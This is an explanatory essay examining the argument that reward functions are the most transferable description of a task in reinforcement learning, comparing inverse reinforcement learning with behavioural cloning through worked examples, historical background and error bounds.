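# The argument that reward functions are the most transferable description of a task

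## Rewards, policies and dynamics

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number it receives at each step. A designer can describe the agent's task with a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, or with a reward function, which is a rule for how much reward each situation or action earns. The argument for reward functions as the most transferable description is that a reward function still describes the task correctly after the surroundings change, whereas a policy often does not. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the argument its standard wording in 2000, when they called the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

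The argument matters most for machines that learn from people, either by copying what a person does or by working out what the person wants and pursuing that. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) restate the case for working out the reward in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a copied policy is tied to the conditions in which the machine learned it, while a reward can "in principle" carry over to conditions the machine has never met. The qualification matters because the reward an algorithm infers from a person's behaviour might fail in new conditions even if the reward the person actually pursues would carry over perfectly.

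### The Markov decision process

Researchers state and test the argument in one mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five main parts:

- a set of states s, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions u;
- the dynamics P(s′ | s, u), the probability that action u in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R, which gives a number for each step;
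- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward one step away worth γ times the same reward now.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) calls an MDP without its reward function an environment. The whole argument depends on separating the dynamics, which belong to the environment, from the reward, which belongs to the task, since either can change while the other stays the same.

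In a small example MDP, an agent starts in state S, where action a takes it to room X and action b takes it to room Y. Both rooms are absorbing, meaning the agent can never leave. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in room X and 0 for each step in room Y or S. The discount factor is 0.9.

A policy π gives the probability π(u | s) of each action in each state. The agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards,

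R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

and its aim is to make the expected return as large as possible. Discounting also has a more concrete reading, which *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) sets out: at each step the agent has a chance of 1 − γ of dropping permanently into a state with no reward. With γ = 0.9 that chance is one in ten, so an agent in room X can expect ten paid steps, counting the first.

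### Values, Q-values and advantages

Three functions measure how well a policy does. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q-function is the expected return of an agent that starts in s, takes an arbitrary action u, and then follows π. The advantage is the Q-function minus the value function.

Q^π(s, u) = E[ R(s, u, s′) + γ V^π(s′) ], averaging over the next state s′

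V^π(s) = the average of Q^π(s, u) over the actions that π takes in s

A^π(s, u) = Q^π(s, u) − V^π(s)

The first two lines are the Bellman equations. They split the return, which may be an infinite sum, into the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. In the chess example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), V is the value of a position under a fixed way of playing, Q is the value of a position together with the next move, and the advantage is how much that move gains over the player's usual play.

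An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. Every finite, discounted MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy. V and Q without a superscript refer to optimal behaviour, so V(s) is the largest Q(s, u) over all actions u.

An agent in room X collects a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9), so V(X) = 10. In room Y it collects nothing, so V(Y) = 0. Door a gives no reward itself but leads to X one step later, so Q(S, a) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The same calculation gives Q(S, b) = 0. The optimal policy therefore takes door a, V(S) is 9, and the advantage of door b is −9.

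### Soft-optimal policies

People do not behave like optimal policies. They slip, hesitate and vary, and a model that gives every inferior action a probability of zero cannot account for a single mistake. Much of the work on inferring rewards therefore assumes a soft-optimal policy, which maximizes reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the choice of action is. A number σ sets the size of the bonus. The equations change in one place, where a smooth maximum replaces the ordinary one:

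V(s) = σ log Σ exp( Q(s, u)/σ ), summing over the actions u

π(u | s) = exp( (Q(s, u) − V(s))/σ )

Better actions are exponentially more likely, and every action has a nonzero probability. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the policy approaches the ordinary optimal one as σ shrinks to zero, and a uniform random choice as σ grows without limit. For any σ between those extremes, the soft-optimal policy is unique, whereas an ordinary MDP can have several optimal policies when actions tie.

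If each room in the two-room example offers the same number of idle actions, the entropy bonus adds the same amount to both rooms. The gap between the soft Q-values of the doors therefore stays at 9, and the odds of choosing a over b are exp(9/σ). The agent takes the wrong door about once in 8,000 tries with σ = 1, 5% of the time with σ = 3, and 27% of the time with σ = 9.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the randomness to model a demonstrator's suboptimal actions as random mistakes. Economists, who arrived at the same formula independently, assume instead that people choose optimally based on something the observer cannot see. The closely related Boltzmann-rational policy applies the same exponential rule to ordinary advantages instead of soft ones. The two policies are the same in the two-room example, because no choice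 after the first door matters, but they generally differ in longer tasks.

### Copying behaviour and inferring rewards

Behavioural cloning learns a policy directly from a demonstrator's actions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe it as ordinary supervised learning. An engineer records which actions the demonstrator took in which states, then trains a model, such as a neural network, until its predicted actions match the recorded ones. The procedure uses no reward, and the learner needs no theory of why the demonstrator acted as they did. If the demonstrator always walks through door a in state S, cloning produces the rule "in S, take a".

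Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward. In the version that Gleave and Toyer present, the algorithm repeatedly computes the soft-optimal policy for its current estimate of the reward, compares that policy's behaviour with the demonstrator's, and adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference.

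Suppose an observer knows that only room X can give reward, that σ is 3, and that the demonstrator goes through door a about twenty times for every time through b. Let w be the unknown reward per step in X. With w = 0, the predicted split between the doors is even, which is far from the observed ratio, so the algorithm raises w. The predicted odds of a over b are exp(9w/3), which reach twenty to one when w is almost exactly 1, the true value. This estimate depends on the observer already knowing σ and which room can give reward. If the demonstrator had been perfectly optimal and never used door b, every positive w would have fitted equally well, a mild case of the ambiguity that affects all inference of rewards from behaviour.

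IRL also works at large scale. Rawat and Rust report that researchers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips, and that it improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

### Swapping the doors

Now suppose someone changes the building so that door a leads to Y and door b leads to X. The dynamics are different, but the states, actions and payments stay the same.

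| Quantity | Original doors | Swapped doors |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step in S, X, Y | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| V(X), V(Y) | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Q(S, a), Q(S, b) | 9, 0 | 0, 9 |
| Advantage of a, of b | 0, −9 | −9, 0 |
| Optimal action in S | a | b |
| Return of the copied policy | 9 | 0 |

An agent with the copied policy still walks through door a and earns 0 of a possible 9, while an agent that has the true reward and replans takes door b and earns all 9. The second agent must know or find out where the doors now lead, because the reward function doesn't specify this.

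A copied table of Q-values or advantages would have failed just as the policy did, because those numbers depend on the old dynamics. V(X) and V(Y) are still correct, but only because nothing changed inside the rooms. If the agent instead moved from X to Y after one step, V(X) would fall from 10 to 1, while the reward for being in X would still be 1.

Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a robot that learns from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. A clone learns to turn right at a certain intersection but has no basis for choosing a turn at intersections the expert never visited. IRL might instead learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies on any street. The clone in this example fails because it lacks data, and more demonstrations in the same city would help. The two-room example shows a different failure. The demonstrator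 visited S every time and the clone reproduces that behavior perfectly, so more data from the original building would only make it more confident in the wrong door.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example where both problems can arise. The cloned policy in this example copies the expert wherever the expert went and acts at random elsewhere. In a new environment, its behaviour can be "quite meaningless", even if it starts from the same point.

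Economists face the same choice between reduced-form models, which summarize what people do, and structural models, which are used to infer what people want. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had some of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has seldom varied them, so past purchases alone reveal little about what Danes would do under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then recomputed the whole market under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars, with a higher one on fuel, could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. This forecast assumes that preferences stay the same when taxes change, just as the two-room result assumes that X is still the room worth reaching.

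To measure how well a reward transfers, researchers compare two agents in the new environment and score both by the true reward. One optimizes the true reward and the other optimizes the inferred one. The transfer loss is the shortfall of the second:

transfer loss = (true return of the policy optimal for the true reward) − (true return of the policy optimal for the inferred reward)

Villin and colleagues call this quantity suboptimality, include the entropy bonus in the returns, and take the worst case over a set of environments. The true reward has a transfer loss of zero by definition. The same subtraction for the cloned policy in the swapped building gives 9, the largest possible loss there.

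### Rewards on states, actions and transitions

A state-only reward R(s) depends on the agent's current state, a state-action reward R(s, u) also depends on its action, and a transition reward R(s, u, s′) depends on the next state as well. The choice between them usually matters little when designing a task, because adding a few states can turn one kind into another, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) observe in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. But it can determine whether a reward inferred in one environment transfers to another.

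The trouble with state-action rewards is that they can absorb the dynamics. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines the reward for a state and action as an expected value, which one computes by averaging over what the environment might do next:

R(s, u) = Σ P(s′ | s, u) R(s, u, s′), summing over the next states s′

A state-action reward formed by averaging over next states depends on the old transition law P. If an algorithm explains the demonstrator's behavior with a single reward of 9 for entering X and nothing afterwards, the Q-values at the doors are the same as under the true reward. Averaged over the original dynamics, this becomes a reward of 9 for taking action a in S. In the swapped building, that averaged reward leads the agent through door a and into Y, for a transfer loss of 9, the same as cloning. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic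 Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) shows how to construct such state-action rewards in deterministic environments, and why they no longer fit once the transitions change.

Keeping the reward on the transition avoids the averaging but creates another problem. In the original building, nobody ever goes through door b and arrives in X, so no behaviour there can reveal the reward for that transition. An algorithm could assign it 9, 0 or −50 and explain the demonstrator's behaviour equally well. After the swap, this is the one transition that matters, and if the algorithm had assigned it −50, the agent would again choose door a.

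A state-only reward for being in room X avoids both problems because it ignores actions and so stays the same whichever door leads there. It suits a demonstrator who only wants to be in X, but misdescribes one who also cares how heavy the door is.

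## Where the claim came from and what it assumes

Engineers and economists inferred objectives from behaviour long before the term "inverse reinforcement learning" existed. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the problem in 1964. Control engineers normally choose a cost function and compute the feedback rule that minimizes it, but Kalman started with a feedback rule and asked whether any cost function of a standard quadratic form would make it optimal.

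A one-variable case shows how this works. A machine has an error x that grows if nobody corrects it, and a motor that pushes it back:

dx/dt = x + bu

Here u is the command to the motor and b is the motor's strength. The engineer wants to keep the total of qx² + u² over time as small as possible, where q says how much errors matter compared with effort. The best rule has the form u = −kx, and its gain k satisfies

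q = k² − 2k/b

With b = 1, an observer who sees a gain of 3 can infer that q is 3. A gain of 1.5 would also bring the error back to zero, but q would have to be −0.75, which would mean that errors lowered the cost. Kalman's form of cost does not allow a negative q, so a rule can bring the error back to zero without being optimal for any cost of the assumed kind.

The same equation shows why it is useful to know the cost function. If the motor loses three quarters of its strength, the old gain of 3 is too weak and the error grows without limit. Solving the equation again with q = 3 and b = 1/4 gives a gain of about 8.4, which brings the error back under control. The encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, still lists the problem's older name, "inverse optimal control", as a synonym.

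### The Lucas critique and structural estimation

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about people. Forecasters had fitted equations to how households and firms responded to past conditions, and used them to predict the effects of new government policies. Lucas objected that people's responses depend on the conditions they face, including how the government sets taxes and manages money, so a new policy will change the responses too. In terms of Markov decision processes, the government's policy is part of the dynamics, and the household's decision rule is a policy in the reinforcement learning sense.

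A household that likes steady spending, plans far ahead, and can save or borrow at 5% interest spreads a one-year income gain of $100 over all the years to come, spending about $5 more in each. If its income rises by $100 every year, it spends the full $100 each year. An economist who had seen only one-year windfalls would conclude that households spend five cents of each extra dollar, and would predict that a permanent tax cut of $100 a year raises yearly spending by $5. The tax cut would actually raise it by $100, even though the household's tastes are the same.

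Lucas's argument gives a reason to expect decision rules to move. It takes for granted that preferences stay where they are.

Economists responded with structural estimation, the approach behind the Danish car-tax forecast. Thomas Sargent applied it to firms' demand for labour in 1978. John Rust's best-known example, from 1987, uses the records of Harold Zurcher, who ran bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin, and had to decide each month which engines to replace. A new engine is expensive, but an old one costs more and more to keep running. Rust estimated the costs that best explained when Zurcher replaced engines, then calculated how many Zurcher would buy at prices that had never occurred, and for which the data therefore contained no behaviour to copy.

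### Russell's question and the sentence of 2000

The problem entered machine learning through a three-page abstract for a conference on learning theory, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998). Russell asked what reward, if any, an agent is optimizing, given its behaviour in various circumstances, what it senses, and a model of its surroundings. He called this inverse reinforcement learning and cited earlier work on it by Sargent and Rust.

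One of Russell's motives was scientific. Researchers were using reinforcement learning to model animals and humans, whose rewards nobody can observe directly. Two studies of horses that Russell cites show the difficulty. In 1981 Hoyt and Taylor found that horses move in ways that use little energy for a given distance, which suggests that they are saving energy. In 1991 Farley and Taylor loaded horses with weights and found that they broke into a gallop at a lower speed than before, but at about the same peak force on their muscles and bones. This suggested that horses switch to a gallop to avoid strain. Changing the horses' dynamics with weights helped to separate two explanations of the same gait.

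The other motive was practical. A learner could try to work out a teacher's goal by watching the teacher, which is useful when the designer knows roughly what matters but not how much each thing matters.

Ng and Russell developed both motives in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which gave the first algorithms for the problem. Existing models of foraging bees treated the reward as a known function of nectar. Ng and Russell pointed out that a bee might also care about flight distance, wind and predators, and that a biologist can't determine the relative weights in advance. The designer of a self-driving car has a similar problem, because "driving well" is easy to recognize but hard to write down as a formula. While other researchers were using demonstrations to learn a policy, Ng and Russell proposed recovering the reward instead. They justified this choice by calling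 the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of the task.

Ng and Russell presented the claim as a presupposition on which all of reinforcement learning rests, and offered no theorem or experiment to support it. It is a fair description of the field. A researcher who gives an agent one point for reaching the exit of a maze can use the same reward in a thousand mazes and let the algorithm find a route through each. But the researcher wrote that reward and knows that it describes the task. Ng and Russell proposed using rewards that an algorithm had guessed from behaviour, and the success of hand-written rewards is weak evidence that guessed ones will transfer. Their experiments, on small grids and a simulated car climbing a hill, tested whether the algorithms could recover a reward in the environment where the behaviour took place. They also acknowledged that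 many rewards fit the same behaviour, including a reward of zero everywhere.

### Matching the demonstrator without finding the reward

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) repeated the sentence almost word for word. It kept the word "presupposition" and made the claim slightly stronger, preferring the reward function to "the policy or the value function". This was Abbeel and Ng's reason for learning a reward function from demonstrations, but the guarantee they proved does not require the learner to find the correct reward function.

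Abbeel and Ng describe each state by a list of k features φ(s), each between 0 and 1, such as whether a car is in the right-hand lane or has just hit something. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, w*·φ(s), with unknown weights w*. For any policy π, the feature expectations are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy can expect to collect:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

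The expected return of the policy is then w*·μ(π). If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, written μ_E, the two returns are also within ε of each other:

| w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E | ≤ ε

This holds for any true weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, so the learner doesn't need to know what they are. It only has to match the demonstrator's feature expectations, which it does as follows:

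1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy collected so far by the widest possible margin.
3. Stop if that margin is no larger than ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

At the end, the designer can inspect the collected policies and pick one, or let the computer combine them. The combined learner draws one policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities chosen to bring its average feature expectations close to the demonstrator's. Each policy except the first, which is arbitrary, is optimal for a different guess at the reward weights, so the final behaviour may not correspond to any single inferred reward.

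Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and that the learner needs at most about

(2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations to succeed with probability 1 − δ. Neither bound depends on the number of states. If the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the learner's performance falls by an amount proportional to the largest error in that approximation.

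All of this applies only to the source environment, because feature expectations depend on the dynamics. To see what can go wrong elsewhere, suppose the two-room building also has a mail room M. Door a now leads to M, M leads to room X, and door b still leads to room Y. The demonstrator earns a reward of 1 for passing through M, wants nothing else, and ends up in X only because M leads there.

The demonstrator's feature expectations are 0.9 for "in M" and 8.1 for "in X", using a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the algorithm starts from a policy that takes door b, which collects neither feature. The widest margin comes from weights in the ratio 0.9 to 8.1, so room X gets nine times the weight of the mail room. The optimal policy for these weights takes door a and matches the demonstrator exactly, so the algorithm stops with zero error even though its reward is badly wrong.

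If a builder then reroutes the corridors so that M leads to Y and door b leads straight to X, a learner that optimizes the inferred reward goes through door b. It never visits the mail room and earns 0 of a possible 0.9. The inferred reward depends only on the state, so that restriction alone does not guarantee that a reward will transfer.

Abbeel and Ng's experiments also stay within the source environment. In one, an agent moved around a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 blocks, a few of which gave reward. Each move had a 30% chance of sending the agent in a random direction. Their algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance with far fewer demonstrations than three methods that copied actions. One of these repeated the demonstrator's action in any square where it had seen the demonstrator and moved at random elsewhere. The other two applied the same rule to every square in a block,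 and never reached the demonstrator's level however much data they had. Besides describing the task by its reward, the reward-based learner had the advantage of a planner that knew the grid's dynamics exactly, knowledge the copying methods did not use.

In the other experiment, one author drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. The algorithm reproduced the character of every style, with the final policies selected by inspection. The weights it inferred for the careful style look sensible, at −0.077 for collisions and 0.032 for the right-hand lane, which that style favored.

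Another driver stayed off the road on the right and returned only to hit cars. This driver spent 71% of the time off the road and 29% in the right-hand lane, yet the algorithm gave the lane a slightly higher weight than the off-road area (0.059 against 0.056). Weights on nine other features, which Abbeel and Ng do not list, may explain the difference. They state that their theory does not guarantee anything about the weights.

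Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* treats the "reward function" in this algorithm as a classifier that looks for differences between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrator's. The learner adjusts its behaviour until the classifier can no longer detect any. On this reading, the algorithm is a good way to imitate someone, and the weights are a tool for finding the remaining mistakes.

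### How later authors repeated the claim

Later writers who repeated the sentence often dropped "presupposition", the word that marked it as an assumption. Jordan Alexander quotes it without that word in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), and gives as a reason that the reward function "quantifies how good or bad certain actions are". This better describes the Q-function, which changes with the dynamics.

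Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to Russell's 1998 abstract and give a better reason for it, the same one that the swapped doors illustrate. In their example, slightly more noise in the effects of actions makes a learned policy unusable, and there is no simple way to repair it. They add that a learner whose environment has extra states can probably extend the reward to cover them, but might have to discard the policy.

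Arora and Doshi apply this reasoning to the *learned* reward, but the property they describe belongs to the true one. More noise does not change what a demonstrator wants, but it can expose an error in an estimate of it. They know that such errors are likely, and later in the survey they list accurate inference and generalization among the field's main unsolved difficulties.

Other authors have been more careful. A McGill University (2024) lecture still introduces the claim to students as a presupposition. Gammelli and colleagues write in their robotics textbook only that a reward is "potentially more informative" than a policy in certain cases. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the sentence as the field's motivation, but points out that several rewards can share one optimal policy, so it is unclear whether an inferred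 reward will work under new dynamics.

The claim held for a four-legged robot in a project described in University of Toronto course slides. The robot first crossed a fairly simple board while its teachers labelled the best path for its body and the best places for its feet. An algorithm inferred a reward from these labels. The robot then received height maps of terrain it had not trained on and used the reward to plan a way across. A list of footsteps from the training board would have been useless there. The reward worked because it described footholds in terms that apply to any terrain, and because the robot had a map of the new ground and a planner that could use it.

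### The four premises

Written out as an argument, the case for inferring rewards has four premises:

1. The reward is shorter than the policy.
2. The designer can state the task as a reward that stays fixed when the dynamics change.
3. An observer can recover that reward from behaviour.
4. The learner can compute a good policy from it in the new environment.

The claim that the true reward transfers assumes that the reward stays fixed and that the learner can plan with it. For an inferred reward, the claim also assumes that the reward can be recovered from behaviour, and most of the technical work since 2000 has addressed that assumption.

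The premise about length supports the word "succinct" but has little direct bearing on transfer. In the original two-room building, "room X gives a reward of 1" and "take door a" are about equally short, but only the reward still describes the task after the doors are swapped. Shortness matters mainly for learning, because a description with fewer unknowns generally takes less data to determine. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations grows with the number of features, so it is only useful when a modest list of features captures what the demonstrator cares about.

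The reward can stay fixed only if the same reward function identifies good performance under every set of dynamics the learner might face. This assumption corresponds to Lucas's assumption about tastes and is just as easy to take for granted. The two-room example satisfies it by construction, since room X gives a reward of 1 wherever the doors lead, but real tasks are not guaranteed to satisfy it.

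The learner needs an inferred reward with a small transfer loss in the target environment, which does not require recovering the true reward exactly. Doubling the true reward, for example, leaves optimal behaviour the same everywhere, and many other errors are harmless too. But a perfect match in the source environment does not ensure a small transfer loss, as the mail room shows. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell also proved in 1999 that a designer can add certain terms to a reward without changing which policies are optimal, so an observer cannot tell from optimal behaviour alone whether such terms are present.

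Authors tend to pass over the last premise quickly. Alexander writes that once the right reward is known, finding a policy is a problem for "standard reinforcement learning methods". Those methods need enough computing power to turn the reward into a plan, and either a model of the new environment or the chance to practise in it.

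## What "robust" and "transferable" mean

Ng and Russell called the reward function both "robust" and "transferable". A description of a task is robust if a small error in it does little harm, and transferable if an agent can still use it after the dynamics change. A description can have either property without the other, but researchers often use the words interchangeably. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), for example, uses "robust" for rewards that keep working under new dynamics, which is transferability as defined here.

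### Small errors in a reward

Suppose a learner has an estimate R̂ that is within e of the true reward R for every possible transition:

|R̂(s, u, s′) − R(s, u, s′)| ≤ e

For any fixed policy, the two rewards differ by at most e at each step, so the two returns differ by at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ)

Let π* be optimal for the true reward and π̂ for the estimate, and write J for the true return of a policy and Ĵ for its return under the estimate. The learner's loss then splits into three differences:

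J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The outer brackets each compare the two rewards on a single policy, so neither can exceed e/(1 − γ). The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ is the best policy for the estimate. Therefore

loss ≤ 2e/(1 − γ)

With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the learner loses at most 0.2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 10, so the loss is at most 2% of that.

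*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) proves the same bound to reuse policies across tasks. The three-bracket argument follows *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024), which notes that similar results are common in inverse reinforcement learning. The argument uses no property of the dynamics, so the bound holds in every environment with the same states and actions, provided the agent plans with that environment's dynamics.

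The two-room building shows that the bound is close to the best possible. If room X gives a reward of 0.51 per step, room Y gives 0.49, and the estimate is 0.50 for both, the agent has no reason to prefer X. If it picks Y, it loses 0.02 at every step after the first, or 0.18 in total.

An error in the learner's model of the dynamics can cause a larger loss. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr derive the exact worst-case error in a policy's estimated value. If the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states at every step, that error can reach 0.83 when γ = 0.9. By the three-bracket argument, planning with that model could lose up to twice as much value, about 1.65, even with a perfect reward.

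The bound also requires the estimate to be close *everywhere*, including on transitions that never occur in the source environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of what happens otherwise. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B. It behaves perfectly until A becomes unreachable, and then goes to C, the worst of the three. Inverse reinforcement learning does not generally produce such an estimate, because many different rewards explain the same behaviour.

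On the other hand, some large errors, such as doubling every reward, are harmless. Gleave and colleagues therefore propose a distance between rewards that ignores rescaling and potential shaping, which means adding the discounted change in some function of the state. They compare the rewards on a broad sample of transitions, including ones that cannot happen in the training environment. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and they prove that the loss under any dynamics is at most

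16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) × distance

Here ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward, and K is large when the sample gives little weight to transitions that the agents make. If the sample covers all transitions evenly, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. In the two-room building that maximum is 18, which makes 16K/(1 − γ) equal to 2,880, so the distance has to be very small before the bound is useful. *STARC* (2023) also reports that the distance gives no bound on the worst-case loss under a different definition of that loss.

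### Small errors in a copied policy

The classical result on behavioural cloning is less favourable. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a clone's errors can compound, so that its loss grows with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result for a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. If the clone picks the wrong action with probability p in the states the demonstrator visits, its total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²p, and in some tasks the difference is that large.

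Suppose a clone is driving a car on a narrow road beside a ditch. The demonstrator never left the road, so the clone has no data on how to get out of the ditch. At each step the clone has a one in a thousand chance of steering into it, and every step from then on is lost. On average, the clone loses about 4.9 steps over 100 steps and about 18.8 over 200, almost four times as many.

The problem is partly the data. Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, in which the clone drives, the demonstrator labels the states the clone reaches with the correct actions, and the clone retrains on all the labels so far. If a single mistake adds at most u to the loss when the demonstrator takes over afterward, a policy with error rate p in the states it reaches loses at most uTp. When a good driver can get out of the ditch in a few steps, u is small and the loss grows only in proportion to T. The learner still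 copies a policy rather than inferring a reward.

Comparing T²p directly with 2e/(1 − γ) is therefore unfair to cloning. The bound for rewards assumes a small error in every state, but the one for cloning assumes it only in states the demonstrator visited. A policy with a small error rate in every state would satisfy the better bound of uTp. Rewards still have an advantage when mistakes are irreversible, because u can then be as large as T and the bound for rewards doesn't change.

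Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that ordinary cloning is also better than the classical analysis suggests. They study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which picks the policy that gives the demonstrated actions the highest probability. Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic, the learner chooses among N candidate policies that include the demonstrator's, and the total reward in a run lies between 0 and B. With n demonstrations, the learner's loss is at most

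8B log(2N/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the task does not appear. For 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 8.5% of B. If every step can pay up to 1, then B equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T instead of its square.

The proof analyzes whole runs instead of single steps. In the ditch example, the clone's loss depends on its chance of leaving the road at any point during the run. A policy that slips with probability p per step would reproduce n perfect demonstrations of T steps each with probability (1 − p)^(nT), so the demonstrations are strong evidence against any slip rate much above 1/(nT). Longer tasks give the clone more chances to slip, but longer demonstrations also provide more evidence against policies that slip. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the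 loss, as a share of the total reward, did not grow with the length of the task.

Quadratic growth can still occur when every step can give a reward and the learner has to fit a separate policy for each time step, or when the demonstrator's policy is stochastic. The second case includes the soft-optimal demonstrators that much of inverse reinforcement learning assumes. Even so, compounding errors are no longer a general reason to prefer rewards to policies.

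### Good behaviour under new dynamics

These cloning results all concern the environment in which the demonstrator acted, so they don't apply to a clone in the two-room building after someone swaps the doors.

Fu and colleagues give an exact definition of a reward that survives such changes. Let 𝒫 be a set of possible dynamics. An inferred reward R̂ is disentangled with respect to the true reward R and the set 𝒫 if both rewards have the same optimal policy under every member of the set:

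π*(R̂, P) = π*(R, P) for every P in 𝒫

Whether a reward is disentangled depends on which dynamics the set 𝒫 contains. If 𝒫 contains only the source dynamics, any reward that explains the demonstrator's policy exactly is disentangled, but it may no longer be if 𝒫 includes even one other dynamics.

The definition is also strict because Fu and colleagues use soft-optimal policies. In the two-room building with σ = 3, doubling the reward raises the odds of choosing the right door from 20 to 1 to about 400 to 1. The doubled reward is therefore not disentangled, even though an agent that acts optimally for it also acts optimally for the original reward.

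*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces the requirement of identical policies with a limit on the loss. A reward is ε-transferable to 𝒫 if

transfer loss under P ≤ ε for every P in 𝒫

The tolerance ε is needed because a learner with a finite number of demonstrations is unlikely to recover the reward exactly. The same ε must hold for all the dynamics in the set, so good average performance is not enough. The returns include the entropy bonus, but the three-bracket argument still works because the bonus depends on the policy and cancels in the outer brackets. A reward within e of the truth everywhere is therefore 2e/(1 − γ)-transferable to *every* set of dynamics.

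A reward that explains the demonstrations almost perfectly has no such guarantee. In an example from the same paper, an agent receives a reward of 1 per step in one of two states and nothing in the other, but the algorithm infers the exact opposite. The algorithm is given demonstrations from two environments, one where actions have no effect and one where they have almost none, so both demonstrators look optimal or nearly optimal under the reversed reward. In a third environment, where actions determine whether the agent leaves the rewarded state, the reversed reward has a transfer loss of about 4.81. An agent that always stayed in the rewarded state there would collect 10.

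The true reward passes both tests by definition. Replacing R̂ with R makes the two sides of Fu and colleagues' equation identical and the transfer loss zero. As long as the true reward is still the right standard in the new environment, the claim that rewards transfer is informative only when it is about inferred rewards, because only then could an experiment contradict it.

### A reward for copying the old policy

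Consider a reward C that pays the agent for doing what the old policy did:

C(s, u) = 1 if the old policy takes action u in state s, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows the old policy gets 1 from C at every step, the most C can give, so the old policy is optimal for C under any dynamics. In the swapped building, an agent that optimizes C walks through door a into room Y and follows the old policy there forever. It collects 10 under C, the maximum, but 0 under the true reward. Its transfer loss is 9, the same as the clone's.

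C is a reward function that just restates a policy. Anyone can rewrite any deterministic policy in this way, so expressing a task as a reward doesn't by itself make the description more transferable.

C is also very robust, in that small errors in it do no harm. Departing from the old policy even once lowers the return under C by at least 1. An agent that optimizes an estimate of C that is off by at most e everywhere loses at most 2e/(1 − γ) of that return, or 20e when γ = 0.9. With that γ and e below 0.05, the agent never departs from the old policy. However, C still fails if someone swaps the doors.

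Algorithms can produce rewards like this without anyone intending it. Fu and colleagues show that a simple version of their method recovers the demonstrator's advantage function. In the two-room building, an agent rewarded with the old advantages would still take door a after the swap.

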